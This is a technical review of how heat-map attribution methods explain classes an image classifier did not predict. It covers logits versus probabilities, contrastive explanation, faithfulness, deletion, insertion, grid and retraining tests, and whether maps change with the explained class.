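# Explaining the classes a classifier did not choose: methods, faithfulness and adversarial inputs

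## What does an explanation for an unpredicted class say?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph as dog, cat or car, or a film review as positive or negative. Most image and text classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a network labelled a given photograph as a dog. For more than a decade, researchers have built methods that try to explain a classification after it is made. These methods most often produce a heat map laid over the photograph, with the parts that mattered in a strong colour.

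A classifier computes a score for every class on its list, and the *predicted class* is the one with the highest score. People usually ask for a heat map of that class, but the same methods can draw one for any other class, such as "cat" or "car" when the classifier predicted "dog". The *explained class* is the one someone computes an explanation for, whether or not the classifier predicted it. When the two classes differ, it is hard to say what the map shows.

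### Scores, probabilities and maps

The last layer of a classification network puts out one raw number per class, the *logit*, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* then turns the whole list of logits into probabilities that add up to one. With $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the probability of that class is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. Because every logit sits in that denominator, the probability of cat depends on the dog and car logits too. It can rise while cat's own logit stays exactly where it was, simply because dog's logit fell.

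Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for this reason. They wanted to generate an image that best represents a given class, and a search that maximises the class's probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on this family of methods, allows the explained output to be either the logit or the probability, but the choice can reverse the answer.

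An *attribution map* gives each part of the input (a pixel, patch or word) a number for its contribution to the output for the explained class. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the map as a list $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$, with one entry for each of the $N$ input features, where $c$ is the explained class. They note that $c$ is usually the correct class, but the definition doesn't require this. By convention, red marks the features that raise the output and blue marks those that lower it.

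Simonyan and colleagues derived their saliency maps by analogy with a linear classifier. In a linear classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $S_c = w_c^T I + b_c$, and the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. Near any one image, a deep network can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes all these derivatives for whichever class the user names. The published maps show only the absolute value of each derivative, so they do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason. A map that keeps the signs is a *signed map*.

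### Three questions about one photograph

A classifier simple enough to explain by hand might split a photograph into three patches (an animal's head, its body, and the grass around it) and compute each logit by adding one contribution from each patch.

| Class | Head | Body | Grass | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.879 |
| Cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.119 |
| Car | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.002 |

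The classifier predicts "dog". Each row is an exact signed map for its class's logit, so any remaining confusion comes from the reader's question rather than the method.

*What supports cat?* The body, with a contribution of 2. The head adds 1 and the grass nothing.

No patch lowers the cat logit, so someone who looks at the logit map for cat to find out why the photograph is not a cat will find only support for cat. By contrast, the head and the body each lower the car logit by 1.

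*Why dog rather than cat?* Answering this question means subtracting the cat row from the dog row. The head contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to the gap between the logits, the body 2 − 2 = 0, and the grass 0, so the head accounts for the whole gap. The body is the best evidence for cat, but it supports dog equally, so it doesn't explain why cat lost to dog. It does help explain why the classifier chose dog rather than car, where the head, body and grass contribute 4, 3 and −1.

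The explanation also depends on whether the explained output is the logit or the probability. Setting the head's contributions to zero for every class lowers cat's logit from 3 to 2, as expected if the head supports cat. But cat's probability rises from 0.119 to 0.468, level with dog's, because dog's logit falls by more. Zeroing the body instead lowers cat's logit from 3 to 1, the largest drop that zeroing any single patch can cause, but cat's probability falls only from 0.119 to 0.114. So for the same classifier and photograph, the head is evidence for cat if the explained output is the logit and evidence against cat if it is the probability.

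Softmax also ignores any amount added equally to all the logits. Suppose the body contributed 0 to dog, 0 to cat and −3 to car, each 2 less than before. Every probability would stay the same, on the full photograph and on any version with patches missing, but the body would no longer support cat. Someone who sees only the probabilities therefore cannot check the claim that the body is the best evidence for cat, which is about logits. The claim that only the head separates dog from cat holds for both classifiers, because subtracting the cat logit from the dog logit cancels the shift.

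Philosophers studied the question "why this rather than that?" well before anyone asked it about a neural network. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that a cause may explain an event against one alternative, the *foil*, but not against another. He uses an example from David Lewis, who went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979. Having good friends at Monash was one cause of his going there, but he had good friends at Oxford too. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, provided that Oxford did not also send one. In the photograph, the body corresponds to the friends and the head to the invitation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology for builders of AI systems, applied the idea to classifiers under the name *contrastive explanation*. To explain why a classifier labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, it is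 enough to cite the six legs, without mentioning the eyes or wings.

Miller also says that people's why-questions always have a foil, even if it is unspoken. This claim is stronger than the argument needs, and some philosophers reject it. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that some why-questions only ask how a fact came about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports Ruben's view that the contrastive turn may have been unnecessary because traditional theories of explanation could deal with contrasts. The dispute matters little for classifiers, because the calculations give different results for different foils whatever "why" means in ordinary speech.

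The choice of foil also determines whether the explanation is informative. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) mapped why a network had classified a bird as a spoonbill rather than a flamingo. The map marked the neck, where the two birds differ, while the ordinary map marked the body's shape and colour. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a photograph of a bull-mastiff has 999 possible foils. Most of them, including golf ball and minibus, produced the same uninformative map, which marked the dog's face. With boxer, a similar breed, as the foil, the map marked the snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues judged these maps by eye, so the maps are better as illustrations of the question than as evidence for the answers.

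Researchers seldom specify which question a published heat map answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that a map highlighting the fur might be a good answer to "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" but irrelevant to "why a dog and not a cat?", and that a reader can't tell from the map alone which question it answers. They distinguish "why husky?" from both "why husky and not shih-tzu?", which names an alternative, and "why dog?", which is about a broader class.

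The same ambiguity appears in real networks. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, fine-tuned a standard image network on 200 bird species and picked photographs for which it gave a second species a probability above 0.1. The maps explaining the logits of the two leading species looked much alike and differed mostly in intensity, but the maps explaining their probabilities were almost complementary, with red in one roughly where the other had blue. The three patches would lead one to expect this, since two similar birds share most of their evidence. The logit maps show that shared evidence for both species, while the probability maps show mainly the evidence that distinguishes them.

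### Faithful or merely convincing

All this assumed that the map was right, but nobody has the table of contributions for a real network, so the map is an estimate. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because they will take it for the program's actual reasoning.

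They therefore argue that people should not judge faithfulness by eye. Someone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and not need the explanation. The correct answers should not be the standard either, because a classifier may be wrong, or right for bad reasons, and a faithful explanation has to show that. In the car row, for example, the grass is the only patch that raises the car logit, so a faithful map for car highlights the grass, even though this looks absurd. A map that left the grass blank would look more sensible but would be unfaithful.

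People are, if anything, more tempted to judge a map by whether it looks right when it explains an unpredicted class. A map for the class "cat" that highlights a cat looks correct whether or not the network used those pixels to compute its cat score.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, define faithfulness for any class, predicted or not. The sign of a feature's score should match the direction in which the feature moves the output, and the size of the score should match how far. In a linear model, one score per feature can meet both conditions for every input. In a nonlinear network, a feature can raise the output in one region and lower it in another, and then its score can be right only near the given input. The paper states the definition for probabilities, so the head should get a negative score for cat, even though it adds 1 to the cat logit. A claim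 that a map is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output, here the probability or the logit.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies, so they called for degrees of faithfulness instead. There is still no settled way to measure the degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Most of the proxies for heat maps involve removing parts of the input and measuring how the score changes.

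### Why anyone asks about the classes that lost

Explanations for unpredicted classes are most commonly used to diagnose errors. When a classifier gets a photograph wrong, the correct class is an unpredicted one, so it is natural to compare its map with the map for the predicted class. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced one of the most widely used heat-map methods, did this for photographs that the network VGG-16 had misclassified. In one of them, the network predicted "sandbar" from the foreground, and the map for the correct label, "volcano", highlighted the volcano. This suggests that the network had detected the volcano but ranked it too low, rather than missing it altogether. The paper concludes that seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations, but this needs some care because "reasonable" is a judgment about plausibility. Eriksson and colleagues give an example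 in the other direction, where the map for the top-ranked species in a bird photograph put heavy weight on a few spots of background. This hints that the network may have been relying on something other than the bird.

If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, a single label describes only part of it, and a separate map for each animal would be useful. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) tested such a picture with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score backwards through the network layer by layer. The maps for zebra and African elephant were the same, and each showed both animals. A contrastive version of the method separated them. *Score-CAM* (2019) reported a similar result for a picture of a dog and a cat, which the network classified as dog. The map for cat covered both animals when its weights were computed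 from logits, but only the cat when they were computed from probabilities.

Some of the overlapping maps are probably failures, and two identical maps for a zebra and an elephant are hard to defend. But overlap alone doesn't show that a map is wrong, because a dog's body can support the cat logit, as it does in the table. Whether a map that covers both animals is wrong depends on what the network computes, which can't be determined from the picture alone.

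In medicine, users often need explanations for the unpredicted classes. A doctor choosing between two similar skin conditions gets limited help from a map for only the one the classifier predicts. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for decision support that starts from the person's hypotheses and gives evidence for and against each, instead of a recommendation with reasons attached. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) introduced such a tool and demonstrated it on skin cancer images, where users can look up positive and negative evidence for different diagnoses. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested the general approach in behavioural experiments. People who received evidence for and against a hypothesis decided more accurately, and relied on the system less, than people who received a recommendation or an explanation alone. They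 were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to disregard the system when it could have helped.

That is decent evidence that the format is useful, but no evidence that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which a text classifier's "explanation" highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would explain how the classifier reached its predictions.

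Lastly, someone may distrust the prediction itself. An *adversarial input* is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier, or the explanation of its output, go wrong. The *attacker's class* is the wrong class that the alteration is meant to produce. Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to the grass that contributes 3 to the cat logit and changes nothing else. The cat logit rises from 3 to 6, and the classifier now predicts cat with a probability of about 0.73. Dog has become an unpredicted class, but the values in its map are still 3, 2, 0, and the grass is now the strongest evidence for cat in the cat map. Anyone who saw both maps would have good reason to be suspicious. A real attacker may also change the evidence for dog, and may target the maps as well as the prediction.

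## How can such an explanation be tested against the classifier?

The usual way to test a map is to remove the parts of the input it ranks highest, run the classifier again, and see whether the score of the explained class drops. Researchers designed most tests of this kind for the predicted class, and several go wrong in predictable ways when the explained class is one the classifier did not choose.

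### Deletion and insertion

The two most common tests, *deletion* and *insertion*, come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). In deletion, the tester sorts the pixels by their scores in the map, sets the top few to a constant value, records the probability of the explained class, and repeats until every pixel has been replaced. In insertion, the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels changed. With a good map, the probability drops quickly in deletion, so the area is small, and rises quickly in insertion, so the area is large.

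Suppose the input has $N$ parts, and let $x_k$ be the input without its $k$ highest-ranked parts, so that $x_0$ is the full input. With $f_c$ for whichever output of class $c$ the tester tracks, the deletion score is

$$D_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{f_c(x_{k-1})+f_c(x_k)}{2}$$

For insertion, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, also subtract the score of the starting image. If $z_0$ is the blurred or blank image and $z_k$ is the same image with the $k$ highest-ranked parts restored, the score is

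$$I_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(f_c(z_k)-f_c(z_0)\bigr)$$

Neither formula requires $c$ to be the predicted class, but in practice it usually is. Petsiuk and colleagues tested only maps for the top class on ImageNet. Some methods do have scores for other classes, including ViT Shapley, which estimates the evidence for every class at once.

The deletion and insertion tests often disagree. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that maps that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives two reasons. Deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from an artificial image far from it. Sharp maps also tend to do well on deletion, and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it stays near the input, but deletion is hard to use for a class the classifier did not choose, because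 that class's score is already low and has little room to fall.

According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to raise the network's confidence along one particular sequence of images. The paper optimised maps directly for that score to examine what the network computed internally in reaching it.

### When the explained class has lost

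The deletion test measures how far a class's score falls, so it works poorly when the score starts low, as it usually does for an unpredicted class. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives the predicted class a probability of 0.99. The other 999 classes share the remaining 0.01, an average of about 0.00001 each. If the network gives every class equal probability on a blank image, each class ends at 0.001. The deletion curve for a typical unpredicted class therefore starts near zero and finishes about a hundred times higher, whatever the map looks like.

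The probabilities also add up to one, so removing evidence for the winning class raises the probabilities of the other classes. This can seriously distort a deletion test, as the three-patch photograph shows. The exact map for the cat logit gives the body 2, the head 1 and the grass 0, and deletion removes the patches in that order.

| Removed so far | Cat logit | Cat probability | Cat log-odds |
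|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.119 | −2.00 |
| Body | 1 | 0.114 | −2.05 |
| Body and head | 0 | 0.212 | −1.31 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.333 | −0.69 |

No other order of removal would make the cat logit fall faster. But the cat probability hardly changes when the body is removed, and it rises when the head is removed, because the dog logit falls by more than the cat logit. On the usual reading of a deletion curve, this makes the exact map a bad one. The area under its probability curve is 0.184. Removing the grass first, then the body, then the head gives 0.154, which counts as better even though the grass contributes nothing to the cat logit. The exact map also does badly on insertion, scoring −0.09 on the formula of Li and colleagues, because the classifier gives cat a higher probability on a blank photograph than on the real one.

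The problem is that the map explained the logit, while the test tracked the probability. A map that matches the test scores each patch by how far the cat probability falls when that patch alone is removed. The body scores 0.005, the grass roughly zero and the head −0.349. Deleting the patches in that order gives a deletion area of 0.153, the lowest of the six possible orders.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, prove a general version of this. Let $\xi_i^y$ be the true contribution of feature $i$ to the logit of class $y$. They call the feature a *weak positive contributor* to $y$ if

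$$1 < e^{\xi_i^{y}} < \mathbb{E}_{k \neq y}\left[e^{\xi_i^{k}}\right]$$

where the average runs over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. Such a feature raises the logit of $y$ and still lowers its probability. For the head and cat, the middle term is $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and the average is mostly dog's $e^3 \approx 20$. The weights explain why losing classes have more of this trouble. When $y$ has lost to a confident winner, the average is close to the winner's own term, so every feature that helps $y$ but helps the winner more will change sign. When $y$ is the winner, the average runs over the losers, and a feature has to help them more than it helps the winner.

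*Log-odds* are a possible compromise. The log-odds of a class are

$$\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c}e^{S_k}$$

Log-odds have no floor at zero. Removing the grass lowers the car probability from 0.0022 to 0.0008, a change too small to see on a plot running from 0 to 1, but it lowers the car log-odds by exactly 1, the amount that the grass contributes to the car logit. Log-odds do not remove the coupling, though, because their second term contains every other logit. They rise whenever the probability rises, as the last column of the table shows.

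Tracking the logit avoids both problems. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) does this in a variant of the tests that removes a concept, such as stripes, from the network's internal representation instead of removing pixels from the image. However, a map can then score well for highlighting contributions shared by all the logits, which don't affect the softmax probabilities. The logit suits a map of what adds to the network's score for "cat", while the probability or log-odds suit a map of what would make "cat" a likelier answer.

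### Most important first against least important first

A single deletion curve mixes the quality of the map with the fragility of the network, since some networks lose confidence whatever anyone removes. A common remedy is to run deletion twice, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and compare. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compute the area between the two curves as

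$$\text{ABC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A(x_k^{L})-A(x_k^{M})}{A(x_0)-A(x_{\text{all}})}$$

where $A$ is the network's accuracy, $x_k^M$ and $x_k^L$ are the inputs after $k$ steps of removing the most and the least important parts, and $x_{\text{all}}$ is the input with everything removed. A faithful ranking should do more damage from the top, which makes the ABC positive. A random ranking should come out at zero.

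Accuracy is a poor measure for a class the classifier did not choose. It records only whether the correct class comes first, so the cat score can double or vanish on a photograph of a dog without changing it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also tracks accuracy in its test comparing the most and least important regions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses a similar measure for text. It removes 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time over 20 steps and tracks how often the predicted label flips, not how far the probability moves. Such a test detects a change in an unpredicted class only if that class overtakes the predicted one.

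The formula also fails if the probability of the explained class replaces accuracy, because the denominator is positive only when the full input scores higher than the empty one. For cat, the denominator is 0.119 − 0.333, which is negative, so the result changes sign. The exact logit map has an ABC of 0.44 when the tester tracks the cat logit and −0.44 when the tester tracks the cat probability.

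### Checking the size of the scores

Deletion uses only the order of the scores, so a map that gave the body 2 and the head 1.9 would do exactly as well as the correct one. Other tests compare amounts. *Sensitivity-n*, which Ancona and colleagues proposed, requires that for every set $T$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output from removing the whole set:

$$\sum_{i\in T}R_i^c = f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus T})$$

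If features interact, a list with one number per feature can't satisfy this for every size of set. The scores that fit the features one at a time will be wrong for a pair whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. So testers draw random sets and compute the correlation between the two sides. *Faithfulness correlation*, which Cai and colleagues trace to Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), is the same idea. The tester picks a set size, replaces random sets of that size with a baseline value, and computes

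$$\text{corr}_T\left(\sum_{i\in T}R_i^c,\; f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus T})\right)$$

Both definitions work for any class, but their results depend on the choice of output. In the three-patch classifier, the map for the cat logit has a correlation of exactly 1 with changes in the cat logit. Its correlation with changes in the cat probability is 0.01 over single patches and 0.72 over pairs of patches. For dog, the predicted class, the logit map has a correlation of 0.81 with changes in the dog probability over single patches. Three patches are far too few for a reliable correlation, but the gap between dog and cat comes from the coupling, which real networks also have.

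Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object that sensitivity-n relies on linearity and ignores the order of the scores. They also object that deletion never isolates the low-ranked parts of an image. For example, if the sky behind an elephant ranks low, it is removed only after the elephant is gone. In one of their examples, removing the top-ranked 30% of the pixels lowered the probability of the predicted class by more than 0.9, and removing more changed little. The same happened with two real explanation methods and with random scores.

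Their alternative, the *salience-guided faithfulness coefficient* or SaCo, removes groups one at a time. It sorts the pixels by score and cuts them into $K$ groups of equal size, with $s(G_i)$ for the sum of the scores in group $i$. The tester replaces each group on its own with the image's mean value, while the rest of the image stays intact, and records the drop $\Delta_i$ in probability. Every pair of groups then counts for or against the map:

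$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,\bigl(s(G_i)-s(G_j)\bigr)}{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(s(G_i)-s(G_j)\bigr)}$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if the higher-ranked group caused at least as large a drop as the lower-ranked one, and −1 otherwise. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a wrongly ordered pair lowers it more when the two groups' scores in the map are far apart.

Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Random scores were near zero on SaCo for all three collections of images, but they sometimes beat published methods on the older measures. SaCo's correlation with those measures was only 0.18 to 0.22, while their average correlation with one another was 0.48. Low correlation doesn't show which measures are right, so the result for random scores is better evidence for SaCo. However, SaCo values depend on how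 many groups the image is divided into. On ImageNet, the best method scored 0.60 with five groups, 0.46 with ten and 0.37 with twenty.

All of this was for the predicted class. SaCo drops the sequence of removals but still tracks a probability, so the coupling between classes remains. With one patch per group, the exact map for the cat logit gets a coefficient of 1 if the tester tracks the logit, but 0.5 if they track the probability. The second coefficient is lower because the map ranks the head above the grass, yet removing the head raises the cat probability.

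### Grids of several pictures

Grid tests need no removal at all. In the *grid pointing game*, the tester joins several pictures of different classes into one image, computes a map for each of those classes, and measures how much of the map falls on the right picture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, give the score for the picture in cell $i$ as

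$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i}A^{+}(p)}{\sum_{p}A^{+}(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the score at pixel $p$. A map that falls entirely on the right cell scores 1. A map that covers a two-by-two grid evenly scores 0.25.

At most one of the four classes in such a grid can be the predicted one, so at least three of every four maps explain a class that the classifier did not choose. No other common test routinely covers unpredicted classes. However, the unpredicted classes in a grid are unusual because each has a clear example somewhere in the image. Rao and colleagues used only pictures that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. A grid can't test a map for "cat" on a photograph that contains only a dog, because there is no correct cell for it. The test also ignores negative values in a map. *How to Probe* (2025) points out that the score is undefined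 for a map without any positive values, and it leaves such maps out.

The grid pointing game can also penalise a faithful map. Rao and colleagues give the example of a grid with two species of dog in opposite corners. The network takes in the whole grid, so the fur of one dog can raise the logit of the other species. A faithful map for either species should then mark both dogs, but the game would lower its score for marking the other dog. Petsiuk and colleagues had earlier made a related criticism of tests that compare a map with a box a person has drawn around the object. If a network uses the road to recognise a car, a map that correctly shows this scores worse on such tests.

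Rao and colleagues got around this by changing the network. In their *DiFull* test, each picture passes through the network separately and has its own final classification layer, so no other picture can affect its score. Any positive attribution outside that picture's cell must be an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything that looks like the class whether or not the network used it. In one example, Grad-CAM marked a second butterfly that could not have influenced the output. A milder version, *DiPart*, keeps the separate final layers but lets some information leak in from neighbouring cells.

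DiFull is the only test here with partly known right answers, which is a major advantage, but it can't show which pixels inside the right cell mattered. It also loses the feature that made grids interesting for losing classes, because each final layer now works on a single picture that the network recognises with near certainty. The explained class is therefore again one that the layer would put first.

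### Masked inputs and retraining

Every removal test has to put something in place of the removed part, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Li and colleagues consider this a critical problem, because the score can change enormously even when the removed pixels don't matter. Petsiuk and colleagues note that in an insertion test, the network may classify a restored region as a balloon if it happens to be oval and the background is plain, so they blur the background.

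The balloon problem is worse for unpredicted classes than for the winner. It usually lowers the winner's score, whether the map is good or bad. But a map for "balloon" with an oval blob in the middle could get an excellent insertion score on almost any photograph.

Removal also changes the input by a large amount, and a map that is accurate for small changes can be wrong for large ones. In an example from Potyka and colleagues, a class has a probability of 0.56 when the only feature, $x$, is −0.5. A small increase in $x$ lowers the probability, but raising $x$ to 1 increases it to 0.73.

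The best-known response to the masking problem is *ROAR* (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester computes maps for the whole dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on masked images, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. By this test, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

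Cai and colleagues think ROAR is at fault because of how it handles negative scores. Suppose part of a kite counts more towards some rival class than towards "kite". It may get a negative score in the map for "kite", and a tester who removes the highest scores first will leave it in place. The new network then learns to recognise kites from what remains, so its accuracy stays high and the map does badly on the test. They therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. In the version that needs the least compute, KAFT-C, the tester retrains only the final layer on a tenth of the data, which is about a hundred times faster than full retraining.

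Cai and colleagues compared the schemes on three small image collections, with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three methods they tried did worse than random. When they kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, came first every time. They say this supports the new schemes, since integrated gradients has the strongest theory behind it. That is weak support, because people run such tests to find out whether the theory holds up in practice. It didn't always hold up on ImageNet, where they measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the top pixels and removing them, summed over all amounts of removal. For integrated gradients, the gap was 21.5 on ResNet50, a standard network, but only 3.3 on a transformer called SwinT, where the method could hardly be told from random.

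A retrained network also differs from the one the map explains. KAFT-C reduces this problem by leaving the hidden layers unchanged. But ROAR and its successors all measure accuracy, so they offer little for testing the map of an unpredicted class. If a retrained network still predicts "dog" from only the pixels that a cat map ranks highest in photographs of dogs, that is no evidence about the cat map.

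### Filling the gaps with adversarial values

Hsieh and colleagues avoid retraining by changing what goes into the gap. Their method, *Adversarial Information Masking* or AIM, first builds an adversarial copy of the whole image, with small changes that push the network away from the correct label. They make the changes just large enough that accuracy on the complete copy falls to about chance. To "remove" a pixel, they swap in its value from the copy:

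$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

where $M$ is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. No black patches appear, and nobody has to guess what a plausible filling would look like.

They compared AIM with setting pixels to zero and with filling them in from their neighbours, on images, sound and recordings of brain activity (EEG). One check was whether random maps get an ABC of zero, as they should. On images, the average was 0.000 with AIM, −0.001 with zeroing and 0.022 with filling in from neighbours, so zeroing did as well as AIM. AIM had a clear advantage over zeroing on EEG, where random rankings of time windows got 0.003 with AIM and 0.126 with zeroing.

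The evidence for AIM on images comes from a different check. Hsieh and colleagues ranked the explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and compared the rankings. On ImageNet, setting removed pixels to zero gave correlations between −0.62 and −0.31 on three networks, so methods that ranked high in one test tended to rank low in the other. AIM gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.61. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours gave higher correlations on ImageNet, 0.76 to 0.82, but Hsieh and colleagues warn that information left behind by the filling can also make the rankings agree.

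This is less useful for choosing an explanation method than the summary suggests. A variant of Grad-CAM ranked as the most faithful method for images under AIM, while Grad-CAM itself ranked first under the other two replacements. But AIM's scores for the two methods were 0.538 and 0.533, a difference much smaller than their standard deviations of about 0.1.

Hsieh and colleagues tracked accuracy and did not test maps for specific classes that the classifier did not predict. Extending AIM to these maps would require a different adversarial copy as well as a different output. The current copy is made by attacking the evidence for the correct label, and an attack on "dog" may well raise the "cat" score. A fair test of a cat map would need a copy that lowers the cat score, preferably without changing the dog score.

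### A case from breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the choice of replacement matters in practice. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran deletion and insertion for seven explanation methods on 116 test scans. They replaced patches with extreme dark values, extreme bright values or the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried *attention masking*, which removes a patch from the transformer's internal computation without replacing it.

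With dark patches, the test barely distinguished the real methods from random maps. Random maps had a deletion area of 0.355 and the real methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, so one of them did worse than random. With attention masking, random maps scored 0.512 and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues therefore recommend attention masking. This seems right for transformers, but other kinds of network have no attention to mask. The evidence comes from one task and one network, whose accuracy was only 0.57.

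They also warn that tracking the predicted class rather than the correct class can change the outcome of a test. This choice matters more at that accuracy, because the network predicts the wrong class for more than four scans in ten. They do not make clear which class their own curves track.

They also asked how much of a method's score comes from targeting a specific class. Some of the methods they tested, such as those that display a transformer's attention, produce the same map for every class. For a fair comparison, they averaged the maps of the class-specific methods over all three classes, ignoring signs. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, so most of its advantage had come from targeting the class. GMAR's barely changed, from 0.445 to 0.444, as one would expect if its maps hardly differed between classes.

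## Do common attribution maps change when the class changes?

Some widely used methods produce almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on the same image. *Class sensitivity* is the degree to which a method's map changes when the explained class changes and the input stays the same. A method with no class sensitivity can't explain an unpredicted class, because it produces the same map for that class as for the predicted one. It is harder to say how sensitive a good method should be, since two classes may really depend on the same parts of a photograph.

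### Where the class enters the calculation

Most image networks consist of layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then apply *ReLU*, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a network with $n$ such layers (and no ReLU after the last), the gradient of the logit with respect to the image $x$ is a product of matrices:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1}\, W_n^T\, v_c$$

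Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $M_l$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which units ReLU let through. The vector $v_c$, which has a 1 for the explained class and a 0 for every other class, is the only term that depends on the class. Any difference between the maps for two classes therefore starts at the top of the network and must remain after multiplication by every matrix below.

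Plain gradient maps are noisy. Springenberg and colleagues proposed *guided backpropagation* in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) and got much cleaner pictures. It changes the rule for passing backwards through a ReLU. Li and colleagues write the new rule as

$$R^{i} = (A^{i}>0)\cdot(R^{i+1}>0)\cdot R^{i+1}$$

where $A^i$ is the activation of a unit, $R^{i+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ordinary gradient has only the condition on $A^i$. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative signal on the way down. An older method, DeconvNet, has only the condition on $R^{i+1}$.

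*Grad-CAM* stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. The output of that layer is a stack of *channels*, each a coarse grid of activations (7 by 7 in ResNet-50). Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each channel $k$ by averaging the gradient of the logit over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

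It then adds up the channels with these weights, applies ReLU and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

$$H^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The activations $A^k$ are the same for every class, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" differ only in the weights they give those activations.

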